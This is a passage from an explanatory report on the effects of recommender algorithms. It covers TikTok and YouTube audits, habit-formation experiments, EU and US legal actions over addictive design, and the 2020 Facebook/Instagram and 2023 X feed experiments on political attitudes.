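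Slow change is just as hard to rule out. These experiments couldn't detect a shift of 0.01 per session, but it could reach 0.5 after 50 sessions if each shift lasted and added to the others. Nobody has shown that this happens, and small persuasive effects may well fade before the next session. There is some evidence against a steady drift. Hosseinmardi and colleagues report that earlier studies followed real viewers for many months and found that, on average, they didn't watch more radical content over time.

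For the years since 2019, there is fairly strong evidence that recommendations have not radicalised large numbers of YouTube's ordinary viewers. That evidence is much weaker for people who were already sympathetic to extreme views. For the years before 2019, when Tufekci made her claim, the main evidence is the comment histories and YouTube's own figures. Testing the claim properly would require recreating the site as it was then, which Hosseinmardi and colleagues believe is impossible.

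## TikTok's feed, habit formation and the legal cases

TikTok's "For You" feed starts playing a video when the app opens and another whenever the viewer swipes, whereas people on YouTube usually pick a video from a list. TikTok viewers mostly choose only when to leave a video, so the system has to infer what they like largely from how long they stay. Regulators and courts have paid particular attention to feeds like this because they suspect they are addictive.

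### Learning from when people swipe

An autoplaying video produces data even if the viewer presses nothing. The literature review *TikTok and Eating Disorders* lists signals such as watch time, replays, pauses and swipe speed, alongside likes, follows and searches.

Suppose someone spends half an hour on YouTube and half an hour on TikTok. On YouTube she picks three ten-minute videos, so the log contains three choices. On TikTok she gets through more than 60 videos, and the log records how long she stayed with each one. TikTok can also test whether she likes baking by playing a baking video and, if she watches to the end, playing another. It can do this before she has searched for anything or followed anyone.

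Titles matter less on TikTok than on YouTube because people don't have to click on one to start a video, but they still keep watching videos that worry or annoy them.

### How fast the feed adapts

Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, measured how quickly TikTok's feed shifts toward a user's interests. EPJ Data Science published the final version in February 2026. Between June and August 2024, the researchers ran 42 bots, each programmed to favor gaming, food or both. Most went through about 3,000 videos over a week. A language model checked each video's description and hashtags against the bot's assigned interest. If they matched, the bot liked the video, replayed it up to three times and followed its creator. Otherwise, it moved to the next video after playing 5–10% of the current one.

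| Bot's interest | Average number of videos before the feed adapted | Matching videos over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 66 | 67.4% |
| Food | 140 | 52.3% |
| Both | 93 | 67.2% |

The researchers count 200 videos as about an hour and a half of browsing, so even the food bots' feeds adapted in roughly an hour.

The bots with two interests responded to gaming and food videos in the same way. Yet in a model fitted to their feeds, the long-run shares are 49% gaming and 18% food. Anyone who saw only the log might conclude that these bots preferred gaming. Baumann and colleagues suggest that TikTok may have more gaming videos or may classify them more easily.

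Bots that were shown more matching videos also got a narrower range of hashtags, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.92. Some of this narrowing is automatic, because gaming videos share hashtags. Roughly a third of the videos still didn't match, even for the gaming bots. Once the feed had adapted, a gaming bot's chance of getting a gaming video was about the same after another gaming video (68.4%) as after anything else (67%).

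These bots signalled their interests more strongly than most people do. The study also lacks a neutral baseline because TikTok removed the bots that had no interests, so the researchers compared each bot's feed with its own early feed and with the feeds of bots that had the other interest. *AutoLike* (2025) cites an earlier analysis in which 30–50% of the videos shown to real users were personalised.

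Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, came closer to testing watch time by itself. Their accounts used TikTok's mobile app and never liked a video or followed anyone. Each account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in the feed, watching those on its topic in full and swiping past the rest within two seconds. Cooking and betting each reached 44.5% of the feed, and fitness reached 38%. For accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed, and fitness and betting made up 1.5% each. The initial search was an explicit signal, but the feed still moved towards cooking in a separate test without a search.

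Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest political audit, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, by training accounts on videos favouring one party. Over 323 runs, Republican accounts got about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more content from the opposing side, most of it attacking Democrats. Likes, views and similar measures didn't explain the gap. The researchers couldn't tell whether it came from the algorithm or from the supply of videos, and they could classify only the 26% of recommendations that had transcripts.

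The audits by Baumann's and Ibrahim's teams may no longer describe the American feed. TikTok's American business got new owners in January 2026, and they plan to retrain the algorithm on American data, according to Backstage's *Cracking the Code*.

### Getting the feed to stop

Kaplan and colleagues also tested how well users can remove a topic from their feeds. They copied accounts by replaying the original account's viewing history to TikTok's servers, then had the copies behave differently. In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for copies that kept watching them, 16% for copies that swiped past them, and 4.75% for copies that marked them "Not interested", about the same as for an untrained account. But the "Not interested" button is hidden in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video, so many users may not know about it.

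In 15 further runs across the three topics, the button beat swiping in ten and did about as well in the other five. The researchers then had some accounts go back to watching the topic:

| Topic | Topic returned after swiping past | Topic returned after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. The bots had changed their behaviour, and the feed had changed in response. Someone who has given up betting and then watches one betting video in a weak moment might be shown more of them. But the bots gave a much stronger signal than that, because they watched every such video they were shown over another 200 videos.

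### Users who train their feeds

Many users have theories about what a feed responds to, and some act on them. In 2024 Sarah Cen and colleagues reported an experiment with a music player. They told some participants that its algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes, and others that it mainly used how long they listened. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often as the second. In a survey afterwards, almost half of the participants said they behaved strategically on real platforms too. Some ignored things they liked to avoid being shown too many similar ones.

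Suppose a woman would get one point of enjoyment from a video of celebrity gossip. She expects that if she watches it, TikTok will show her three more, each half a point worse for her than the video it replaces. Watching would leave her half a point worse off, so she swipes past it. In the log, she appears to dislike gossip. If she later hears that TikTok has stopped counting watch time, she may start watching these videos, and she will appear to have developed a taste for gossip even though only her belief about the algorithm has changed.

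Strategic behaviour also complicates experiments. People may like fewer posts in a chronological feed, where a like doesn't affect what comes next, even if they see the same posts and enjoy them just as much. Users have also organised to watch and like posts they think a platform is suppressing, which a recommender may record as personal taste. Nobody knows what share of ordinary swipes is strategic, but it may well be small, since most people have little reason to deliberate over a 30-second video.

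### Habit as a change in demand

Bot audits can't show whether a feed changes people's tastes, because bots have none. Research on habit comes closer to showing this. Economists call a product habit-forming if using it now raises demand for it later. That makes habit a kind of preference shift, because demand changes while the options stay the same.

In *Digital Addiction* (2021; published in the American Economic Review in 2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured habit formation in a 2020 experiment. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from this time.

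| Period | Use compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Three weeks with payment | 56 minutes a day less (39%) |
| The next three weeks | 19 minutes less |
| The three weeks after that | 12 minutes less |

After the payments stopped, both groups had the same apps and no financial reason to stay off them, but people who had used them less still wanted them less. This is some of the best evidence that using social media changes later demand for it.

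Part of the effect may have other explanations. Someone who posts less for three weeks gets fewer replies and notifications, and the apps have less recent data for choosing what to show her. She may return to a duller feed, in which case her options have changed too. The experiment measured how much people used the apps, not which posts or opinions they preferred.

The other half of the researchers' definition of addiction is a self-control problem, or using something more than one would have chosen in advance. To measure this, they gave a random group a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Most of these limits couldn't be overridden immediately. The tool was optional, but 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to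 the tool.

Habit makes a self-control problem worse, because overuse today raises demand tomorrow. In the payment experiment, each minute cut from daily use led to a further daily cut of 0.34 minutes over the next three weeks (19 divided by 56) and 0.21 minutes over the three weeks after that. If these later cuts kept shrinking at the same rate, they would total about 0.92 minutes. By this rough calculation, a permanent cut of 22 minutes a day would grow to about 42. The researchers' full model gives 48 minutes, so they attribute 31% of use to self-control problems. This figure depends on the model's assumptions about how demand responds and how habits fade.

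Participants correctly predicted that if they used the apps less, they would want to use them less later. But they hardly cut down early to make the paid weeks easier, even though they knew about the payments three weeks in advance. This early reduction was about 12% of what the model predicts for people who fully take habit into account. People don't seem to consider how today's use will affect tomorrow's, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what they want in the long run.

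In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) stress how much people differ. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes to daily use for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Paying people to cut down raised their well-being by 0.09 SD, mainly because they could concentrate better. It had no detectable effect on happiness, anxiety or depression. They also point out that people can overuse a product and still benefit a lot from it, and that a habit can be good for them if it reflects learning.

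It also cites work by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2025), who found that social media seems to benefit users until one counts the harm to people who stay off it. Some people may use an app mainly to avoid missing out, though they would rather it didn't exist.

### Separating ranking from the other features

Neither the payments nor the limits changed how the apps worked, so the 31% can't be attributed to ranking. TikTok wasn't among the apps, and short videos have become much more popular since 2020. The participants were adults, with an average age of 34, while most of the public argument is about children.

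Ranking decides which item comes next. Autoplay starts it without a decision, infinite scroll removes the point at which a feed would end, and notifications bring people back to the app. All of these except ranking would work just as well with a chronological feed. Twitter's tests found that ranking itself kept people on the site longer, but an experiment would have to vary the features separately to show how much each one adds. Suppose it found these average times per day:

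| | Without autoplay | With autoplay |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Ranked feed | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |

Ranking alone adds ten minutes, autoplay alone adds five, and the two together add 25, so ten of those minutes appear only when a platform has both. There would then be no single answer to how much of the increase is due to the algorithm. Banning autoplay would reduce use by 15 minutes on the ranked feed but only five on the chronological one.

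Extra time isn't necessarily a sign of addiction either. Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. They say more research on this distinction would help lawmakers and courts. A platform could get useful evidence by asking people today whether they want autoplay turned on tomorrow.

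### The European Commission's findings

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess "systemic risks", including risks to mental health and to minors, and to consider how their recommender systems affect those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. Article 40 requires them to give approved researchers access to internal data for studying these risks, and to let researchers use data that is already public.

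The European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024. In October 2025 it reached preliminary conclusions on researchers' access to public data, according to Eunews (2026). That access matters because researchers can use bots to see what TikTok recommends, but not what real people watched or how it affected them. Viewing logs alone wouldn't solve the feedback-loop problem, so the results of TikTok's randomised tests would probably be more useful.

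On 6 February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design is addictive, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says that TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission had examined TikTok's risk reports and internal data, reviewed published research and interviewed experts on behavioural addiction. It wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender.

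The Commission also says that TikTok's screen-time tools are too easy to dismiss. This fits the 2020 experiment, in which people used the apps less when most limits were hard to override. The Commission's claim that constant new videos put users' brains into "autopilot mode" is harder to assess, because the announcement doesn't cite the research behind it. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

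In July the Commission made similar findings against Facebook and Instagram over infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations (MediaPost, *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The finding of 6 November 2026 is specifically about ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which interacting with videos about sadness, isolation or body image leads the feed to show more of them. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials called the finding the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

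The Commission objects that TikTok treats repeated viewing of such videos as "positive signs of interest" (press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act*, 2026). In the mobile-app audit, watching fitness videos quickly filled the feed with them, which supports the Commission's description of how the feed reacts. The audit didn't test whether the videos became more extreme or harmed anyone. The Commission is concerned about repetition, whereas "rabbit hole" in the YouTube debate usually means increasingly extreme recommendations.

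In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) writes that TikTok accepts in its 2025 risk report that repeated viewing can harm well-being even if each video follows the rules. The company uses what it calls dispersion models to avoid showing a series of similar videos on sensitive themes, but its report doesn't specify how much repetition these models allow. TikTok rates the remaining risk as "medium" and supports this rating with the number of rule-breaking videos it removed. Isola objects that dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so removals can't show whether it works.

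TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). None of the findings on design or recommendations is final. TikTok can examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. So far TikTok has settled one part of the investigation, on advertising transparency, through binding commitments in December 2025.

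A final decision against TikTok wouldn't establish that its feed changes what people want, because the Commission can find a breach of Articles 34 and 35 if the company hasn't properly assessed or reduced a risk.

### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in the design of their platforms. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%. TikTok and Snapchat had settled with her before the trial.

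Section 230, an American law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so KGM's lawyers argued that the platforms' design was defective, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), the jury had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her mental health problems; it did not have to be the only cause. The companies pointed to abuse at home documented in her medical files, and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor.

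Zuckerberg, testifying for Meta, asked why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience. This is the argument from revealed preference, and the 2020 experiment is evidence against it. Participants spent hours a day on their apps, but many would have given up money for a tool to keep them off those apps.

The verdict provides little evidence about recommenders. The jury considered the platforms' design as a whole, including features that would work without ranking, such as beauty filters and notifications. It didn't have to decide how KGM would have fared with a chronological feed, or whether recommendations had changed her preferences. The case also concerned only one person, so there was no control group. The internal documents shown at the trial, like those on Facebook's 2018 ranking change, are better evidence of what the company knew and wanted than of what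 its ranking did to users.

In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026) and denied a new trial (Sunil, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026). Meta and Google had both appealed by mid-July (Talk 650 KSTE, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). The case was a test for about 2,000 similar lawsuits, many of which will depend on the same argument about design.

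## The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 American presidential election, Meta, then called Facebook, worked with academics to change the feeds of thousands of randomly chosen users. This changed much of what they saw but had little effect on their political attitudes.

### An earlier experiment without consent

Facebook had already published a well-known experiment on its feed. This 2012 test, described earlier, hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* explains that each group had its own control group. The control groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random, so the researchers could separate the effect of the posts' emotion from the effect of seeing fewer posts.

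The shifts in what people wrote were tiny, the smallest being 0.001 standard deviations. The researchers, Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, argued in 2014 that even this shift mattered at Facebook's scale, because it could add up to many emotional posts a day across the site. In one person, a change of that size would be too small to notice. *Everything We Know About Facebook's Secret Mood Manipulation Experiment* quotes the researchers' argument.

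Users in the earlier experiment hadn't known they were part of it, and its publication caused an outcry. In the 2020 experiments, the researchers changed the feeds only of people who had agreed to take part.

### Who controlled the study

Researchers inside Meta started the project with Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who led 15 other academics. The academics proposed the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, add that the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text and were not paid for the work, and that Meta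 couldn't block any results. The researchers registered their analysis plans before they had the data.

Meta altered the feeds, and its software estimated which users were liberal or conservative and which posts were political. The academics got platform-wide data only in aggregated form. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin-Madison professor who evaluated the collaboration as its independent rapporteur, said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. He also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, according to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Meta's influence is therefore more a reason to ask which experiments weren't run than to distrust the published numbers. But outsiders can't easily repeat the work, which *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* attributes partly to the use of platforms' own classifiers.

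Meta recruited participants by placing survey invitations at the top of their feeds in August and September 2020. Iyer reports that 1.3% of the 14.6 million Facebook users who saw an invitation agreed to take part. These participants spent 73% more time on Facebook than its average monthly user in the United States. The researchers weighted the survey results to make them more representative.

The changes to the feeds ran from 24 September to 23 December. Participants answered up to five surveys. The ones that measured effects on attitudes came after the election, while the feeds were still changed, so they should have picked up even effects that would have faded soon after the feeds went back to normal.

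### Three changes to the feed

Andrew Guess and colleagues reported two of the experiments in 2023. In one, with about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, a random group got chronological feeds. In the other, also with about 23,000 Facebook users (Princeton SPIA, 2023), a random group saw no reshared posts. Nyhan and colleagues ran the third on 23,377 Facebook users. For a random half, they ranked everything from "like-minded" sources lower in the feed. These sources were friends, Pages and groups that Meta's software classified as being on the user's political side.

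| On Facebook | Control group | Chronological feed | No reshares | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of feed from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Share of feed from the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Untrustworthy content, relative to control | – | +69% | −31% | −28% |
| Time spent, relative to control | – | −21% | −5% | No detectable change |

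The −28% comes from a narrower measure, which covers only sources that Facebook had identified as repeatedly posting misinformation.

On Facebook, the chronological feed contained 15% more political content and 43% less uncivil content than the ranked feed. Facebook's ranking had apparently reduced political content and content from untrustworthy sources while increasing uncivil content. On Instagram, the chronological feed increased political and untrustworthy content by less, and it didn't reduce uncivil content. Some people used the time they saved for other apps, including TikTok and YouTube.

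Removing reshares cut political news by more than half and left participants less able to recognise real news events from the past week. In Grossmann's interview *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* (2023), Guess explains that most political news on Facebook arrived through reshares, and more of it came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Blocking reshares therefore removed some misinformation and a larger amount of accurate news.

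In the third experiment, the average person in the control group saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. In the treatment group, the average person saw 255, with 92 from like-minded sources. More of the replacement posts came from politically mixed sources than from the other side, because few people follow many accounts they disagree with and so little opposing material is available to fill a feed.

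The rate at which people commented on or reshared the like-minded posts they still saw also rose, by 0.13 SD. Nyhan and colleagues take this as a sign that people seek out congenial material and that ranking can't fully counteract this. But the ranking system still chose which like-minded posts to show after the demotion, and it presumably kept those with the highest predicted engagement. As in the earlier cooking example, the rate may have risen because the posts were better rather than because people's taste for them grew.

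### How small an effect the surveys could miss

None of the three experiments detected an effect on affective polarization or on how far apart people were on political issues. In the like-minded experiment, seven of the eight main estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth, on whether people's votes and views of candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056 SD but less precise. None of the 272 planned subgroup estimates was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

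Nyhan and colleagues conclude that they can rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more in either direction, or about 0.1 SD for the seven more precise measures. An effect of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. That is small for an individual, but American attitudes have also moved slowly. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that affective polarization has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so a change of 0.1 SD would equal nearly five years of that growth.

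The estimate for affective polarization was much closer to zero than to the limit, so an effect as large as the limit is unlikely. An effect of 0.01 SD would have been too small to detect. If a feed had that effect every three months and the effects accumulated, they would add 0.04 SD a year, about twice the national trend. As Guess says, three months is long for an experiment in political communication, but some participants had used Facebook for more than a decade. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the results differed between newer and long-time users. This is only weak evidence about long-term effects, because other media had helped to form even the newer users' views.

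The timing may also have kept the effects small, because weeks before a presidential election most people have heard the arguments many times and chosen a side. Political content made up only about 7% of what the median user saw on Facebook, and people also got political information from television, radio and friends. These are good reasons to expect small effects in late 2020, but a feed could have a different effect when an issue is new and people have no opinion yet.

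Showing people fewer like-minded posts may also affect them less than showing them more would. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce such posts because increasing them might have harmed people. Similarly, switching from a ranked feed to a chronological one could have a different effect from switching the other way, as the 2023 experiment on X suggests.

A later paper from the project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), reported null results for advertising too. Removing political ads from some users' feeds for six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on polarization, knowledge or turnout.

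### Emergency changes to the ranking

The most serious dispute about the chronological-feed experiment concerns its control group. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's ranking, which it called "break glass" measures. They were meant to slow viral posts and limit inflammatory ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*. The paper by Guess and colleagues compared chronological feeds with Facebook's ordinary ranking but didn't mention that that ranking had changed partway through the experiment.

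In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used separate data on links shared on Facebook to estimate the effect of the temporary changes. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the temporary changes may account for a considerable part of that difference, and that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual ranking protects people from misinformation.

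Untrustworthy sources supplied 2.6% of the ranked feed and about 4.4% of the chronological one, so the ranked feed contained 41% less untrustworthy content. If the measures had cut the ranked figure by 24% for the whole experiment, it would have been roughly 3.4% without them. The ranked feed would then still have contained 22% less than the chronological feed, so the measures would account for almost half of the gap.

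The true correction could be smaller, since the drop began on 3 November, 40 days into a 91-day experiment. It could also be larger, because a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the measures' effect, as Bagchi and colleagues note. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi's team used outside ratings of news outlets, while Guess's team counted all posts from sources with repeated misinformation reports.

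Guess and colleagues replied in a letter published with the criticism in *Science*. They had already acknowledged in their paper that the results might have been different with another ranking system. According to Courthouse News, Wagner told the journal's editor that Facebook had publicly said it was changing its algorithm, but that the researchers hadn't discussed this widely. The paper's warning was correct but too general, because it didn't mention that the experiment had already compared the chronological feed with more than one ranking system.

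The measures matter less for the other two experiments, because the treatment and control groups in both had ranked feeds. Comparisons between the groups should still be fair, though the results are for ranking in an unusual period.

The criticism also concerns what people saw, so it isn't evidence of a hidden effect on attitudes. But if the control group's feed was cleaner than usual, the experiment can't show whether a chronological feed would have led to different attitudes than Facebook's normal feed.

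Bagchi and colleagues also conclude, more hopefully, that a company can reduce misinformation through ranking when it chooses to. They point out that the academics had to register their plans in advance, while Meta could change its algorithm without doing so. A company that knew it was being studied could improve its feed only while the study lasted.

### Effects that pass through other people

The researchers also changed the feeds of individuals whose friends nearly all kept the ordinary ranking. As in Twitter's own experiment, people with chronological feeds still saw posts that others had found in ranked feeds and reshared. A stable control group wouldn't have solved this problem.

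Suppose a survey measures people's hostility towards the other party from 0 to 100. Ranking adds one point by changing a person's own feed and five points by changing what their friends say and share:

| | Own feed chronological | Own feed ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Friends' feeds chronological | 50 | 51 |
| Friends' feeds ranked | 55 | 56 |

Suppose hostility is 56 when everyone's feed is ranked, 55 among users if ranking is turned off only for them, and 50 if it is turned off for everyone. An experiment like those in 2020 compares 55 with 56 and finds an effect of one point. A larger sample would make that estimate more precise but would still leave out the other five points, which come through users' friends. The effect through friends could also go in the opposite direction, in which case the experiment would exaggerate the effect of ranking.

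Other research on Facebook shows that effects through friends can be large. *Social influence and political mobilization* describes an experiment during the 2010 congressional elections that randomised messages encouraging people to vote across 61 million users. The messages increased turnout by about 60,000 votes directly and by another 280,000 through friends. The indirect effect was limited to close friends, who probably also knew each other offline.

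Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, found that rain changed the emotional tone of people's posts and of their friends' posts in cities where it wasn't raining, so the friends couldn't have been reacting to the rain themselves. Neither study tested ranking, so neither provides a number for the table.

Ranking's effect on publishers is even harder to study by randomising readers. The experiment on like-minded sources demoted them for about 11,700 people, roughly one in 20,000 of Facebook's American users. A Page with a million American followers would have had about 50 of those people in its audience, too few for its staff to notice a difference. If ranking makes publishers write angrier posts, as some said it did after Facebook's 2018 change, people in both the treatment and control groups would have seen those posts.

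The same difficulty applies to norms. People learn what they can say about their opponents from how everyone around them talks, including people who don't use Facebook, so altering a few thousand feeds wouldn't change those norms.

To capture these effects, researchers could randomise whole communities, such as towns or universities, whose members mostly interact with each other. The estimates would be much less precise, because 200 towns provide only 200 units to compare even if they contain a million people. Friendships would still cross community boundaries, and national publishers would still write for everyone. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) proposes combining experiments at a suitable scale with models of how effects spread. It argues that companies and regulators often can't work out what to change from average effects alone.

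### Paying people to leave

Researchers have also paid people to stay off the platforms entirely. This comes closest to comparing using a platform with not using it, but it removes groups, event invitations and messages from friends along with the ranking.

Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran the first large American deactivation experiment before the 2018 midterm elections. They studied 2,897 Facebook users and paid some of them to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. In 2020, a much larger team, including many of the academics who ran the feed experiments, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27% of each sample $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The rest got $25 for staying off it for only the first week, so the experiment measured the effect of five more weeks away.

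| Effect of leaving Facebook | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.06 SD, not statistically significant | −0.03 SD, not statistically significant |
| Polarization on issues | −0.10 SD | None detected; effects beyond 0.04 SD ruled out |
| Knowledge of recent news | Fell | −0.10 SD |

The two estimates for affective polarization are compatible, and both suggest slightly less hostility among people who left the platform. The 2020 interval ran from −0.062 SD to almost exactly zero. Its midpoint is about as large as a year and a half of the national trend.

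The results for issues conflict. Allcott and colleagues suggest that this may be because a presidential election surrounds people with political argument even if they leave Facebook, or because the 2020 survey happened to ask about issues that respond differently. Participants' reports give some support to the first explanation. In 2020, people who left either platform said they got political information about one time a week less than the control group, which averaged 26 times a week. If those reports are right, giving up Facebook for over a month removed only about 4% of people's contact with political news.

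Leaving Facebook had a clearer effect on what people did. An index of political participation fell by 0.17 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and 0.09 among those who left Instagram, mostly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions online. Turnout didn't change detectably. People who left Facebook knew less about the news but may have been a little less likely to believe false stories, much as in the experiment that removed reshares.

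People who deactivated their accounts also felt slightly better. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott 2025) found that an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations (SD) for Facebook and 0.041 SD for Instagram. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, which reports a similar experiment during the 2022 French presidential election, combines several such studies and estimates an average gain in well-being of 0.05 SD.

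People who had been paid to leave Facebook spent 23% less time on it than the control group from the end of the payments until late December. Those paid to leave Instagram spent 15% less. This fits the evidence of habit formation in *Digital Addiction*, though people also trusted political information from the platform slightly less after their time away.

Leaving Facebook removes its ranking, so the small effects of leaving on polarization limit how much the ranking could have polarized these users during those weeks. The limit isn't strict, because other parts of Facebook could have had the opposite effect. If ranking added 0.10 SD of hostility and contact with friends who vote differently removed 0.07 SD, people who left would become only 0.03 SD less hostile. Ranking could also still affect people who gave up Facebook for six weeks, because they talked to friends who hadn't and read news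 from publishers who were competing for attention on it.

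## The 2023 experiment on X's feed

The 2020 experiments moved people off a ranked feed but not onto one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did both in the summer of 2023, without help from X. People who switched to the ranked feed became slightly more conservative on several political issues, while those who switched to the chronological feed showed no comparable change.

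### One random assignment, two experiments

X already let users choose between the ranked "For You" tab and the "Following" tab, which was then chronological. The researchers could therefore change what people saw without X's cooperation, just by paying them to use one of the tabs.

The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. After a first survey in July 2023, each person was asked to use a randomly assigned feed until a second survey about seven weeks later. They earned $2.50 for using that feed and returning for the second survey, and could earn up to $10 in total, partly by running a browser extension that saved posts from their feeds. In all, 4,965 people completed both surveys.

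Before the experiment, 76% of participants used X's default ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. About half of each group had to switch. Comparing those who switched with those who stayed gives the effect of turning ranking on for people who started on the chronological feed, and the effect of turning it off for people who started on the ranked feed.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
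|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Policy priorities that match Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative towards Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Conservative accounts among those followed | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

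The matching priorities are subjects that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The last two rows cover fewer people than the others. (The paper's text describes the last row as the chance of following any conservative account, but one of its charts labels the measure a share, and the margins of error fit a share.)

### Opinions moved, but party feeling didn't

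Gauthier and colleagues also combined related questions into indexes. Switching to the ranked feed raised an index of engagement by 0.14 SD. It also moved an index of all questions on policy and current news by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The effects on answers about policy priorities, Trump and the war in Ukraine were all between 0.08 and 0.12 SD.

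Switching to the chronological feed moved the index of opinions only 0.02 SD, also in the conservative direction. This part of the experiment had three times as many people as the other part, so a small sample doesn't explain the missing effect. Based on the published figures, a liberal shift of more than about 0.03 SD is unlikely.

The difference between the two estimates looks real, though one being statistically significant and the other not wouldn't be enough to show that. If turning ranking off undid the effect of turning it on, the second estimate should have been about −0.12 SD. The two estimates depart from that pattern by 0.14 SD, nearly three times the standard error, which would rarely happen by chance.

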